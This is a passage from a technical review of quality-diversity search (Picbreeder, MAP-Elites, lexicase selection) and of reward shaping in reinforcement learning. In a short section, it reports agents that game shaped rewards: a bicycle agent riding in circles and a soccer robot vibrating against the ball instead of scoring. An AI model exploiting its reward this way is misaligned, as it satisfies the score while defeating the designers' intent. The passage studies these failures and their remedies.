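A bad result with one measure of similarity might be due to that measure rather than to objectives in general. Woolley and Stanley expected this objection and argue that a better measure would make the results worse. The early ancestors of the Eye look nothing like an eye, so a more accurate measure of likeness would give them lower scores.

Dean and Cheney, in *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, tested a more sophisticated score on five images, four of them from Picbreeder. Their score compares the features that a trained image-recognition network extracts from two images, which is closer to human judgement than comparing pixels. They also tried two changes to the search. One gave each CPPN extra inputs made of sine and cosine waves, to help it draw fine detail. The other used gradient descent to adjust the weights after every change to a network's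 structure, so that selection could judge a new structure at closer to its full potential. They made 40 runs of each version, with these average results:

| Version, all using the new score | Similarity to target (maximum 1) |
|---|---|
| NEAT | 0.44 |
| NEAT with wave inputs | 0.43 |
| NEAT with gradient descent | 0.62 |
| NEAT with both | 0.71 |

Gradient descent requires much more computation, but plain NEAT reached only 0.50 even when Dean and Cheney ran it for longer to compensate. The version with both changes came closest to every target, although it still had trouble with a dolphin. With a pixel score, plain NEAT produced only simple, blurry images. The new score alone was not enough, but a search that pursued the target got considerably closer with both changes. The failure that Woolley and Stanley had blamed on the objective was therefore partly due to the optimiser.

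Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019), in *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, went back to comparing pixels but changed which images competed with each other. They used MAP-Elites, a quality-diversity algorithm that keeps an archive of the best solution of each kind. According to Gaier's thesis, the algorithm sorted images into kinds by the number of connections in the network and by how poorly an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, could reproduce the image after training on the current archive. Unfamiliar images could therefore stay in the archive even if they looked nothing like the target.

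In 16 runs of each method at 28 by 28 pixels, NEAT produced little more than round blobs, while MAP-Elites consistently produced recognisable, though imperfect, skulls. Gaier traced the ancestors of one of the best images and found that their scores had repeatedly fallen and recovered. One ancestor scored so much worse than its parents that NEAT would probably have discarded it, but its descendants soon occupied most of the best places in the archive.

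This is good evidence that keeping varied solutions can help a search succeed when its score is misleading. It is much weaker evidence for abandoning objectives, because MAP-Elites still selected for similarity to the skull within each kind. The family tree also doesn't prove that the low-scoring ancestors were necessary. MAP-Elites keeps many low-scoring images and uses them as parents, so the ancestry of an unsuccessful image would probably contain similar drops in score. Gaier doesn't report a comparison with such images.

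The choice of baseline also matters. *Can the Problem-Solving Benefits of Quality Diversity Be Obtained Without Explicit Diversity* (2023) objects that Gaier and colleagues, like many others, compared their method only with single-objective search, and that few studies compare against multi-objective search. *Objectives Are All You Need* (2023) argues that deceptive problems can be solved without explicitly maintaining diversity.

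*MAP-Elites enables Powerful Stepping Stones and Diversity for Modular Robotics* (2020) did include a second objective. It compared MAP-Elites with two objective-based searches, one of which also rewarded diversity. MAP-Elites found the best robots, and their ancestors were more varied and scored higher than those in the other searches. Good stepping stones evidently don't have to score badly. But the study counts every ancestor as a stepping stone, including any that contributed nothing useful. In *The Role of Stepping Stones in MAP-Elites* (2025), Nadizar, Rusin and colleagues tried to refine the definition by mapping the paths that searches take between solutions.

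### The same skull from a different network

A search can reach the skull by aiming for it. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to train a network with a fixed structure to output the skull, and it learned to produce the same image as the Picbreeder network. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote the paper, and their case against objectives here is about the quality of the solution, not whether the search finds one.

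To compare the two networks, they rearranged the Picbreeder network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. A CPPN's only input is a position in the image, so they could draw each hidden neuron's output as an image and see how each network built up the skull.

They call the trained network's internal organisation a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one concept with several separate mechanisms, and entangled because mechanisms that should be independent affect one another. In an image generator, for example, changing the neurons for hair colour might also change the leaves in the background. The Picbreeder network came much closer to their ideal, a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism that doesn't interfere with the rest.

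Changing a single weight in the Picbreeder network was much more likely to vary a meaningful feature of the image than changing one in the other network. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes this in causal terms, as two networks that agree on every observed output but respond differently to an intervention. This matters for a search because mutation is a random intervention. A well-organised network is more likely to have useful descendants, so it may be a better stepping stone than another network with the same score.

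Kumar and colleagues suggest that fractured representations could limit how well large AI models generalise, create and keep learning. For instance, a model that had learned arithmetic separately for calculus and for physics might improve at one without improving at the other. They present this as a hypothesis, and a comparison of small networks that each draw one image can't establish it for large models.

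Kumar and colleagues' comparison also doesn't show that the objective caused the disorder, because the Picbreeder network differed from the one trained by gradient descent in other ways. It grew from a small network, evolved by mutation and had human breeders. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that gradient descent might do better if it pursued novelty, and that evolution towards a fixed target can also produce fractured networks. Woolley and Stanley's experiment is useful here because it used NEAT throughout, and its networks for the simplest targets were indeed bloated. But breeding without a goal doesn't guarantee a tidy network. Dean and Cheney cite a 2018 study by Joost Huizinga, Stanley and Jeff Clune in which the network for Picbreeder's dolphin scored low for modularity and hierarchy.

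### Goals that people reached by pursuing them

People have achieved many ambitious goals on purpose. In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon by the end of the decade, and NASA did so in 1969. On the way, Gemini astronauts practised docking two spacecraft in Earth orbit. None of the Gemini missions went near the Moon, so they would have scored almost nothing on a measure based on distance from it. NASA flew them because its engineers had worked out that a landing would require docking.

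Planners like these reason backwards from the goal instead of simply keeping whatever looks most like it, so they can value a step that brings no visible progress. The argument against objectives applies best to a search guided only by the score, or to a goal so distant that nobody can work out what it requires.

Stanley and Lehman accept in their book that objectives work when the goal is only one stepping stone away. On that view, the Moon was within reach in 1961 because large rockets and crewed capsules already existed, and nobody had built the first rockets as part of NASA's plan. A medieval king with the same ambition would have failed however much he spent. This reply is plausible, but it could make the argument impossible to refute, because if every success is taken to show that the goal was closer than it seemed, no success can count against it.

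Researchers can test the claim by measuring how ambitious a goal is before the search begins. Lehman and Stanley did this with 360 randomly generated mazes, measuring difficulty by the length of the shortest route. They evolved small programs to steer a robot, selecting for novelty, for closeness to the goal, or at random, and ran each method ten times per maze. Novelty search solved significantly more mazes than the other two methods and did better on long routes. But all three got worse as the routes got longer, and none reliably solved more than a few of the mazes whose shortest route exceeded 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley concluded that beyond a certain complexity, it may be futile to seek a specific goal from a random starting point, even with novelty search.

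## Quality-diversity algorithms, from 2011

Novelty search gives the designer no way to specify which behaviours are good, so it didn't refine the walking gaits it found. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016) explains that this limitation led researchers to bring performance back into the search.

Methods that treated novelty and fitness as separate objectives already did this, but they compared every candidate's score with every other's, so the pressure for quality concentrated on whichever kind of solution scored highest. Lehman and Stanley compared this to racing bacteria and butterflies against bears and badgers. The race would find the fastest animal, but it wouldn't help find the fastest butterfly. Quality-diversity algorithms instead treat every kind of solution as equally important.

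### Competing only with neighbours

Lehman and Stanley introduced the first quality-diversity algorithm, novelty search with local competition, in 2011. It scores each candidate on its novelty, measured against its 15 nearest neighbours, and on how many of those neighbours it outperforms. A creature that moves at speed 2 and beats 14 of its neighbours therefore scores higher on local competition than one that moves at speed 9 and beats only five. In the algorithm's first test, a single run evolved virtual creatures with many different bodies and ways of walking. Ordinary evolutionary algorithms usually need many separate runs to produce such variety.

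*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) points out several drawbacks. Local scores are still compared across the whole population, so the search can neglect a creature that is only slightly better than its neighbours when others beat their neighbours by more. Early in a run, a creature's nearest neighbours may also be very unlike it. And since both scores depend on the rest of the population, it is hard to predict where the search will concentrate.

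### MAP-Elites

Mouret and Clune's alternative, MAP-Elites, replaces the neighbours with a fixed grid. The designer chooses a score and a behaviour descriptor, and divides each measurement in the descriptor into ranges. Each combination of ranges is a cell, which can hold one solution. The program then works as follows:

1. It generates some random solutions and puts each in the cell that matches its behaviour. If several belong in the same cell, it keeps only the best.
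2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a changed copy of the solution there, by mutation, crossover or both.
3. It measures the new solution's behaviour and score.
4. If the matching cell is empty or holds a solution with a lower score, the new solution takes the cell. Otherwise the program discards it.
5. It returns to step 2.

The score plays no part in the choice of parents. It matters only when two solutions belong in the same cell.

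Suppose that we want fast robots of different heights and weights. The grid has four cells, and the search starts with two random robots, a short, light one with a speed of 3 and a tall, heavy one with a speed of 1. In this invented run, the last four columns show the speed of the robot in each cell:

| Parent | Child | Short, light | Short, heavy | Tall, light | Tall, heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
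| – | – | 3 | – | – | 1 |
| Short, light (3) | Short, heavy (2) | 3 | 2 | – | 1 |
| Tall, heavy (1) | Tall, light (4) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Short, light (3) | Tall, light (2) | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Tall, light (4) | Short, light (6) | 6 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Short, light (6) | Short, heavy (5) | 6 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The fastest robot at the end is short and light, but its grandparent was the tall, heavy robot with a speed of 1. A search that kept only the two fastest robots would have dropped that grandparent as soon as the first child appeared. MAP-Elites kept it because no other tall, heavy robot had been faster.

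The grid also gives designers information that a single best solution can't. Mouret and Clune describe earlier work on soft robots in which evolution rarely used a stiff, bone-like material, though the designers wanted it to. They could have rewarded bone directly, but they didn't know how much to ask for, and the search might have used too much. If the descriptor includes the amount of bone, MAP-Elites looks for the best robot at every level of bone.

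Mouret and Clune tested MAP-Elites on small neural networks that had to recognise patterns on both halves of an eight-pixel retina. The score was the share of the 256 possible inputs that a network classified correctly. The descriptor recorded each network's connection cost and modularity. Over 20 runs, MAP-Elites filled more of the grid than novelty search with local competition, random sampling or an evolutionary algorithm that selected only for performance. It also found better networks, even when Mouret and Clune compared only the best network from each run.

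They describe these data as preliminary, and the comparison has weaknesses. The performance-only algorithm had no protection against premature convergence, even though the problem was already known to be deceptive. Novelty search with local competition filled fewer cells than random sampling, which suggests that its settings may not have suited the task.

### Parents from other cells

The invented grid shows goal switching, in which a solution from one cell produces a child that becomes the best in another. Mouret and Clune looked for it in the retina experiment by tracing where the best networks came from. Most parents were fairly close to their children on the grid, and none in the sample was more than half the grid away. But the full lineages of four randomly chosen networks often passed through many different regions.

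Like the skull's ancestry, such lineages don't prove that the detours helped. A better test is to prevent switching and see whether the results get worse. Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Clune ran this test in 2015 with a system called the Innovation Engine. It evolved images and used a neural network trained on photographs to sort them into 1,000 categories, such as churches or obelisks. Each category was a cell, and an image's score was the network's confidence that it belonged there. A poor image of a church could therefore become the ancestor of a good image of an obelisk. According to Mouret and Clune, the combined search found higher-scoring images than separate searches for each category.

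*Many-objective Optimization via Voting for Elites* (2023) reports a similar effect in a method that also evolves images, with cells that correspond to different subsets of 14 objectives. The method worked with as few as 50 stored solutions and beat a simple single-objective search. Its performance depended on parents producing children that were best at a different subset of the objectives than their parents.

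### Robots that recover from damage

A varied collection is also useful when the task changes after the search has ended. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) used MAP-Elites to prepare a six-legged robot for injuries not specified in advance. The robot had 18 motors, and 36 numbers described each gait. The descriptor recorded the share of time each leg spent on the ground as one of five values from 0 to 1, giving 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. After simulating millions of gaits, MAP-Elites had filled about 13,000 cells (later work describes one gait that used no feet).

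When the real robot slows down, it uses this collection to guide a short series of experiments:

1. It tries a gait that the simulation predicts will be fast.
2. It measures its actual speed and updates the predictions for that gait and for similar ones. If a gait that relies on a broken leg fails, for example, the program also lowers its predictions for other gaits that rely on that leg.
3. It chooses another gait, balancing high predicted speed against uncertainty.
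4. It stops when a gait reaches at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait.

Cully and colleagues tested the robot 40 times in each of six conditions and compared its median speed with that of a standard gait designed by hand:

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
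| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| Makeshift repair to one leg | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

The robot typically needed eight trials and about a minute to recover from a damaged leg or missing legs. The same approach worked for a robotic arm with eight joints that had to drop a ball into a bin. The arm adapted to 14 kinds of damage, usually in less than 30 seconds.

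The hand-designed gait was easy to beat because it couldn't adapt. A more informative baseline applied the same kind of trial-and-error learning directly to the 36 numbers, without the collection of gaits, and found no working gait. Many of the stored gaits were slower than the best one for an intact robot, so a search for the single fastest gait would have discarded them. Some of them became the best available once the robot was missing a leg.

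### When the descriptor has little to do with success

The designer's choice of grid also determines which solutions the search will protect. Pugh and colleagues call a descriptor aligned with quality if finding new behaviours also tends to lead to higher scores. Their two signs of alignment are that solutions with the same behaviour have similar scores, and that the best possible scores are similar in neighbouring parts of the behaviour space. A robot's final position in a maze meets both conditions if the score is that position's distance from the goal.

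Suppose instead that the descriptor records only the direction the robot faces when it stops, divided into eight ranges. One robot is in a dead end two metres from the goal, and another is on the correct route but seven metres away. If both face north, they compete for the same cell, and the robot in the dead end wins. The same can happen in the other seven cells, leaving eight robots that face different ways in the same dead end. If the descriptor were final position, the two robots would occupy different cells and both would survive.

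Pugh and colleagues found that descriptors unaligned with quality make it harder to find good and varied solutions, and that on sufficiently deceptive problems the search may never find the best ones. Most published applications use such descriptors. For example, a designer may want robots with different numbers of legs, even though adding legs doesn't in itself improve walking. To address this, Pugh and colleagues use several descriptors in the same run, so that an aligned one can guide the search while another provides the variety the designer wants.

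A descriptor doesn't always have to be chosen so carefully. When Cully and colleagues picked six measurements at random from a list of 63, the damaged robot still recovered about as well. But all 63 described how the robot moved, so even a random selection probably separated gaits that depended on different legs.

### What theory proves

Experiments like these can't show whether MAP-Elites did better because of its grid or because of some other difference between the algorithms. *Quality-Diversity Algorithms Can Provably Be Helpful for Optimization* (Qian, Xue and Wang, 2024) therefore compared MAP-Elites with an algorithm that keeps as many solutions as the grid has cells and mutates them in the same way. That algorithm replaces the worst solution in its whole population when a new one scores higher, whereas in MAP-Elites a new solution competes only within its cell.

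One of their problems is to choose at most k of n items, such as places to put sensors. Adding an item never lowers the score, but it helps less when the selection already contains more items. The descriptor is the number of items chosen, so each cell holds the best selection of a given size. Qian and colleagues proved that MAP-Elites reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible score within an expected number of evaluations on the order of

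n²(log n + k)

No algorithm that runs in polynomial time can guarantee a higher share for every problem of this kind.

The proof follows a path from cell to cell. Mutation first removes items until the program finds the empty selection. From any selection of fewer than k items, adding the right item closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible score. To do that, the program has to pick the right cell, which has a probability of at least 1/(n + 1), and change only the right bit, which has a probability of at least 1/(en). Each addition therefore takes at most en(n + 1) attempts on average, or about 27,500 for 100 items. After k additions, the remaining gap is at most

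(1 − 1/k)ᵏ ≤ 1/e

of the best possible score. A selection of three items may score much lower than one of ten, but it stays in the grid as a stepping stone because the two never compete.

A simple greedy method that tests every remaining item at each step and adds the best one has the same guarantee. For 100 items and k = 10, it needs at most 1,000 evaluations. The proof works because the descriptor lays out the steps in order, which lets MAP-Elites imitate the greedy method, and the proof gives no such guarantee for descriptors that don't do this.

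The other problem is to choose sets that together contain all m elements and have the lowest total weight. Here the descriptor is the number of elements covered, and MAP-Elites finds a collection whose weight is at most (ln m + 1) times the minimum, again in polynomial time. Qian and colleagues also constructed a case where the rival algorithm fails. One set contains every element and has weight 2ⁿ, while each of the other n − 1 sets contains a single element and has weight 1. The best solution is to choose all the single-element sets. But if every member of the population has only the large set, mutation must remove it and add all the others at once to find anything better.

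Their proof that the rival needs exponential time on average relies on an extremely unlikely start. For 50 sets, its probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁵⁶, but escaping then takes about 10⁸⁵ attempts, which is enough to make the average enormous. Such an average doesn't show what happens in a typical run, but in this example typical runs probably get stuck too. About half of all random selections include the expensive set, and these beat selections that leave elements uncovered. The search can then save money by dropping the cheap sets, which leads it into the trap.

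Qian and colleagues note that the known guarantees for MAP-Elites match those for a multi-objective algorithm that treats the descriptor as an additional objective. Their results therefore show that protecting solutions of different kinds can help, but not that doing so requires a grid.

### Splitting the objective instead

In *Objectives Are All You Need*, Ryan Boldi, Li Ding and Lee Spector go further and use no measure of diversity. They split the objective into parts and choose parents with an existing method called lexicase selection. To pick each parent, the program puts the parts in a new random order and keeps only the candidates that score best on the first part. If several are tied, it keeps those that score best on the next part, and so on.

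One of their tests was the knight's tour, in which a chess knight has to visit every square of the board exactly once. The score is the number of squares it visits before breaking a rule, up to 64. This is deceptive because a tour that misses only one square may have to change almost completely before it can include it. Boldi and colleagues divided the board into 4, 16 or 64 regions and counted the visited squares in each region as a separate objective. In an invented example with four regions, three tours might score as follows:

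| Tour | Region 1 | Region 2 | Region 3 | Region 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 48 |
| B | 16 | 10 | 5 | 3 | 34 |
| C | 4 | 6 | 9 | 15 | 34 |

A search that selects the highest total always picks A. Lexicase selection picks B whenever region 1 comes first and C whenever region 4 comes first, so B and C each become the parent a quarter of the time. B's perfect coverage of its corner may be worth passing on even though the rest of its tour is poor.

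Over ten runs, lexicase selection improved as the number of objectives increased, and with 16 or 64 objectives it found longer tours than MAP-Elites. Both methods used the same number of evaluations and the same kind of mutation. Lexicase selection also did better on a common measure of combined quality and diversity, the sum of the scores in a MAP-Elites grid. It did so even though MAP-Elites works directly to raise that sum and lexicase selection never uses the grid to choose parents.

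They also tested a deceptive maze like the one from the original novelty search experiments. The robot earned a reward at each step for the distance it moved towards the goal. If we write d₀ for its starting distance and d_T for its final distance, these rewards add up to

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … = d₀ − d_T

so the total depends only on how close the robot finishes, which is the same misleading score as before. Splitting the sum reveals progress that the total hides. Suppose that one robot drives eight metres towards the goal and stops in a dead end. Another takes the correct detour, losing five metres in one region and gaining four in the next before it stops. Their totals are 8 and −1. But in the region where the second robot gained four metres the first gained nothing, so the second becomes the parent whenever that region comes first.

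The search never solved the maze with the undivided objective. MAP-Elites solved it, and every version with several objectives solved it sooner. Lehman and Stanley ended their 2011 paper by arguing that people must be willing to abandon their highest goals in order to achieve them. Boldi and colleagues suggest dividing the goals into parts and working on the parts in random order.

These results show that a search can get past a deceptive objective without measuring how its solutions differ. The search may still need variety, because lexicase selection works by keeping specialists that selection on a single total score would eliminate. Splitting the maze by region also uses the robot's position, as the MAP-Elites descriptor does. Boldi and colleagues partly answer this objection with a version that splits the rewards by time, for example into the four quarters of a run. This version does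 about as well on the deceptive maze and requires less knowledge of the task than a descriptor does. But on a maze where the aim was to reach many places with little energy, how well the search explored depended on how they split the score.

The knight's tour is weaker evidence against MAP-Elites than the maze is, because its descriptor was only the last square the knight reached. Short and long tours can end on the same square, so the descriptor is poorly aligned with success by Pugh and colleagues' first test. MAP-Elites might have done better with another descriptor. Lexicase selection needs an objective that it can divide into parts, so it doesn't suit problems where the score shows only whether the finished solution works.

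### Replacing the grid and the hand-made descriptor

A grid becomes impractical when the descriptor has many measurements. At the resolution that Cully and colleagues used, 16 measurements would require about 150 billion cells. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, remove the grid and let each solution count for nearby behaviours as well as its own. If solution n has quality fₙ and behaviour bₙ, the value of the collection at any behaviour b is

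v(b) = maxₙ fₙ exp(−‖b − bₙ‖² / 2σ²)

where σ determines how far a solution's influence reaches. Adding up v(b) over the whole behaviour space gives the score for the collection. Since this is hard to calculate, their algorithm, SQUAD, maximises an approximation:

Σᵢ fᵢ − Σ_{i<j} √(fᵢfⱼ) exp(−‖bᵢ − bⱼ‖² / γ²)

The first sum rewards quality, and the second penalises pairs of solutions that behave alike. Two solutions of quality 9 that behave identically score 18 − 9 = 9 together, the same as one alone. At a distance of γ they score 14.7, and far apart they score almost 18. A larger γ therefore pushes the solutions farther apart, which usually lowers their quality somewhat.

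Hedayatian and Nikolaidis compared SQUAD with six other algorithms. It was slightly behind the best rivals on a test problem with four measurements, but ahead of them with 16. On a task of reproducing a picture with coloured circles, its solutions averaged 83.4 for quality, against 76.0 for the best rival, although one rival covered slightly more of the behaviour space. SQUAD improves its solutions by following gradients, so it works only when it is possible to calculate how a small change to a solution would affect both its quality and its behaviour. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis leave deceptive problems that lack such gradients to future work.

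SQUAD still needs someone to choose the measurements. *AutoQD* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) learns them from the policies. It records the situations a policy meets and the actions it takes, and turns this record into a long list of numbers. Policies that do similar things in similar situations get similar lists. *AutoQD* then finds the few directions in which the lists vary most, giving more weight to policies with higher returns, and uses these directions as the descriptor. It recalculates the directions as the search discovers new policies.

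They tested AutoQD on six simulated control tasks, mostly walking or running, with three runs each. They placed the policies from every method in a grid based on the usual hand-made descriptors and added up the returns. AutoQD had the highest total on all six tasks, even against a search that used those same descriptors. On the four-legged Ant, for example, its total was about twice as high.

Other measures were less favourable on two of the tasks. For a robot called HalfCheetah, AutoQD found many varied but slow ways to slide forward with tiny joint movements. For a two-legged walker, it focused too much on the feet and missed gaits that lifted the whole leg. The extra weight for successful policies could also be a disadvantage on a deceptive task. If the policies with the highest returns are all in the same dead end, the program will learn to distinguish them from one another and may miss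 the differences that matter for getting out.

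## Shaped rewards as a source of traps in reinforcement learning

An agent that earns 1 for reaching the exit of a maze and 0 otherwise may never reach it by chance. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that designers therefore often score the agent by its distance from the goal instead. Others add small rewards for partial progress.

The term "shaping" comes from animal training. In Parr's lecture *Shaping* (2024), a trainer teaches a dog to fetch slippers by rewarding it first for entering the closet, then for going near the slippers, and finally for picking them up. The trainer stops rewarding each step once the dog has learned it, whereas a reward function in reinforcement learning usually keeps rewarding it.

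### Rewards for going in circles

*Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998) describes training an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first the agent was rewarded for driving towards the goal but not punished for driving away. In a passage quoted in Klassen's lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm report that the agent rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle that led towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

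Klassen reduces the problem to four places in a row. The last step, into the goal, gives a reward of 100, and every other step gives −1. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each earlier step toward the goal. An agent that goes straight to the goal gets 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. But it can also step back for −1 and forward again for +2, gaining 1 each time. Without discounting or a time limit, the agent can always increase its total reward by repeating this loop once more before entering the goal.

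In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell discussed a robot soccer player that got extra reward for reaching the ball. In Parr's account, the robot "vibrated" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score.

Under the rewards as written, circling and vibrating could earn more than reaching the goal or scoring. These behaviors were unintended optima, unlike a dead end that traps a robot, and a better learning algorithm might only have found them sooner. Shaping can also trap an agent on its way to the goal.

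### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell found a way to rule out the first kind of failure. The designer gives every situation s a potential Φ(s), a number that estimates how promising it is. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight that makes later rewards count for less. An agent that moves to a better situation gains reward, and it loses reward if it moves back.

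Over an episode that passes through the situations s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extra rewards are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, as does every later term except the last. The sum is therefore

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, the discounted shaping rewards add up to −Φ(s₀), where Φ(s₀) is the potential of the starting state. This total is the same for every policy from a given start, so shaping can't change how the policies rank.

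The guarantee holds only if the program uses the same discount factor for the shaping as for the task and, in a task that never ends, the potential stays within fixed bounds. The requirement that the potential be zero at the end of an episode matters most in practice. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives a counterexample with two possible final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, and the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Without discounting, an agent that starts at a potential of 0 gets a total of 1,000 for reaching the first state and only 110 for reaching the second. Setting both final potentials to zero restores the true values, 0 and 100. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the rule also applies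 when a time limit cuts an episode short.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on a 2012 result by Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko that the guarantee survives when the potential changes during training. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that the standard guarantee no longer applies directly in this case. The two claims are compatible because the terms cancel only if the program subtracts the same number when it leaves a situation that it added when it arrived, even if its estimate has changed in between.

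Parr notes that any other kind of extra reward for moves between states, apart from a rescaling of the original reward, will change the best policy in at least one task.

### The best policy and the learned policy

The theorem guarantees that potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't guarantee that learning will reach that policy. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows how limited the effect of this shaping is. Many reinforcement learning algorithms keep Q-values, which are estimates of the future reward that will follow from each action in each situation. Wiewiora compared a learner that receives the shaping reward with one that instead has the potential added to its initial Q-values. If both have the same experiences, they make identical updates, and with any of the usual ways of choosing actions, they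 also behave identically.

Potential-based shaping therefore acts as a first guess at the values, and a bad guess can make learning much slower. Wiewiora notes that if the initial values are too low, the time needed to first reach the goal can grow exponentially with the number of situations and actions. With optimistic initial values and no randomness in the environment, this time grows only polynomially.

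Shaping can fail even with a perfect potential. Müller and Kudenko trained an agent to cross a 25-by-25 grid, with each square's potential set to the highest return obtainable from it. The shaped reward was zero for optimal moves and negative for all others. The agent soon found a good route when its Q-values started at 0, but it hadn't converged after 100,000 steps when they started at −1 or 1.

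Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and all Q-values start at −1. Pushing against a wall earns slightly more than −0.01, which raises its estimate above −1. The agent now prefers pushing to the actions it hasn't tried, one of which may be optimal. If all values start at 1 instead, even the optimal move does worse than its estimate, so the agent has to try the other actions too. Müller and Kudenko correct for the effect of the starting values by adding a constant to the potential. But they can't add it at the end of an episode, where the potential must be zero, so the correction can push the agent towards ending the episode wherever it can, or away from ending it at all.

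### Distance as a deceptive reward

Learning from a shaped reward can fail in the same mazes as fitness-based search, and in the same way. Suppose a robot starts 10 metres from the exit. At each step it earns a reward equal to the reduction in its straight-line distance to the exit, and it earns 1 more for getting out. Without discounting, the step rewards add up to the starting distance minus the final distance, as in Boldi and colleagues' maze. This is potential-based shaping with Φ = −distance only if the final potential is zero, which is true at the exit but not when time runs out anywhere else.

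| Where the robot ends | Final distance | Total reward | Total with zero final potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the exit | 0 m | 11 | 11 |
| In a dead end | 2 m | 8 | 10 |
| On the correct detour | 15 m | −5 | 10 |

The ordinary total ranks unsuccessful robots by their final distance, just as the fitness function did in the maze experiment. Reaching the exit is still best, but a policy that is only starting to learn the detour will often run out of time. If it reaches the exit with probability p and otherwise ends 15 metres away, it beats the dead end only when

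11p − 5(1 − p) > 8

so it has to succeed more than 81% of the time. A policy that succeeds half the time scores worse than one that never succeeds. With a zero final potential, its average is 10 + p, and any success at all is an improvement.

Zeroing the final potential removes the false optimum, but it also gives all failures the same total reward. An evolutionary algorithm that compared only these totals would get no guidance from the shaping, and neither would basic REINFORCE, which weights each episode by its total return. Correct shaping can guide only a learner that uses individual rewards before the final correction has affected its estimates, and the guidance can still be wrong during that time.

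Suppose the robot is in the dead end, 2 metres from the exit, and the only way out leads to a spot 3 metres from the exit. Pushing against the wall earns 0 and backing out earns −1, so a learner that hasn't yet seen what lies beyond prefers to push. With a discount factor of 0.99, pushing even earns 0.99 × (−2) + 2 = 0.02 per step. At 20 metres from the exit, a robot could retreat by almost 20 centimetres per step and still earn a positive reward. Müller and Kudenko show that such errors are unavoidable for any continuous potential. A small penalty for every step helps, because it makes the dead end look worse the longer the robot stays there.

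Measuring distance along the corridors would reward backing out, but agents can still get stuck. *Think before Go* (2026), which studies robots that search for the place shown in a photograph, reports that agents trained with this kind of reward can easily fall into short back-and-forth movements when corridors are ambiguous.

### Agents that stop trying

In *Keeping Your Distance*, Trott, Zheng and colleagues (2019) tested distance rewards on tasks where they expected local optima to interfere. The agent received a reward of 1 if it ended an episode close enough to the goal, and otherwise a penalty equal to its final distance from the goal. They trained the agent with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method.

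With a distance reward, an agent in a two-dimensional maze consistently ended up in a corridor at the top and never reached the goal in five runs. A simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze got stuck behind the wall. Methods that explored without a distance reward did a little better, but none found the goal in every run.

The third task needed no detour. The agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and had to switch some on to copy a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels. A hill-climber that changed one pixel at a time would solve this easily, because every correct change reduces the distance. But the agent was learning a policy, and its early actions were close to random. If the picture has 10 pixels on, switching on a random pixel in the blank grid increases the distance about 94% of the time. The agents quickly learned not to switch pixels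 on, and then made no progress. In a similar construction task in Minecraft, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

The pixel task shows that whether a score is deceptive can depend on the search method. A program that edits pictures follows the score straight to the goal, while one that adjusts the probabilities of its actions gets trapped by the same score.

Trott and colleagues propose a remedy called Sibling Rivalry. The program runs the same policy twice from the same start and lets each run's final position act as a place for the other to avoid. A run that misses the goal gets

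min(0, −(distance to goal) + (distance to sibling))

Suppose one run ends in a dead end 2 metres from the goal. A sibling run that ends 4 metres from the goal and 2 metres from the dead end gets −2, while a sibling that ends 7 metres from the goal and 6 metres from the dead end gets −1. The second sibling scores higher even though it ends farther from the goal. In each pair, the program usually updates only on the run that ended farther from the goal. It also uses the closer run if that run reached the goal or the two ended near each other.

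With this change, PPO reached the goal in every run on both mazes, learned the pixel task, and learned to build the Minecraft structures with high accuracy. The method resembles novelty search in rewarding distance from another solution, but it keeps the objective and has no archive. In a long U-shaped maze where almost every place on the way out scored worse than the dead end, the method worked only with a carefully chosen threshold for excluding runs.

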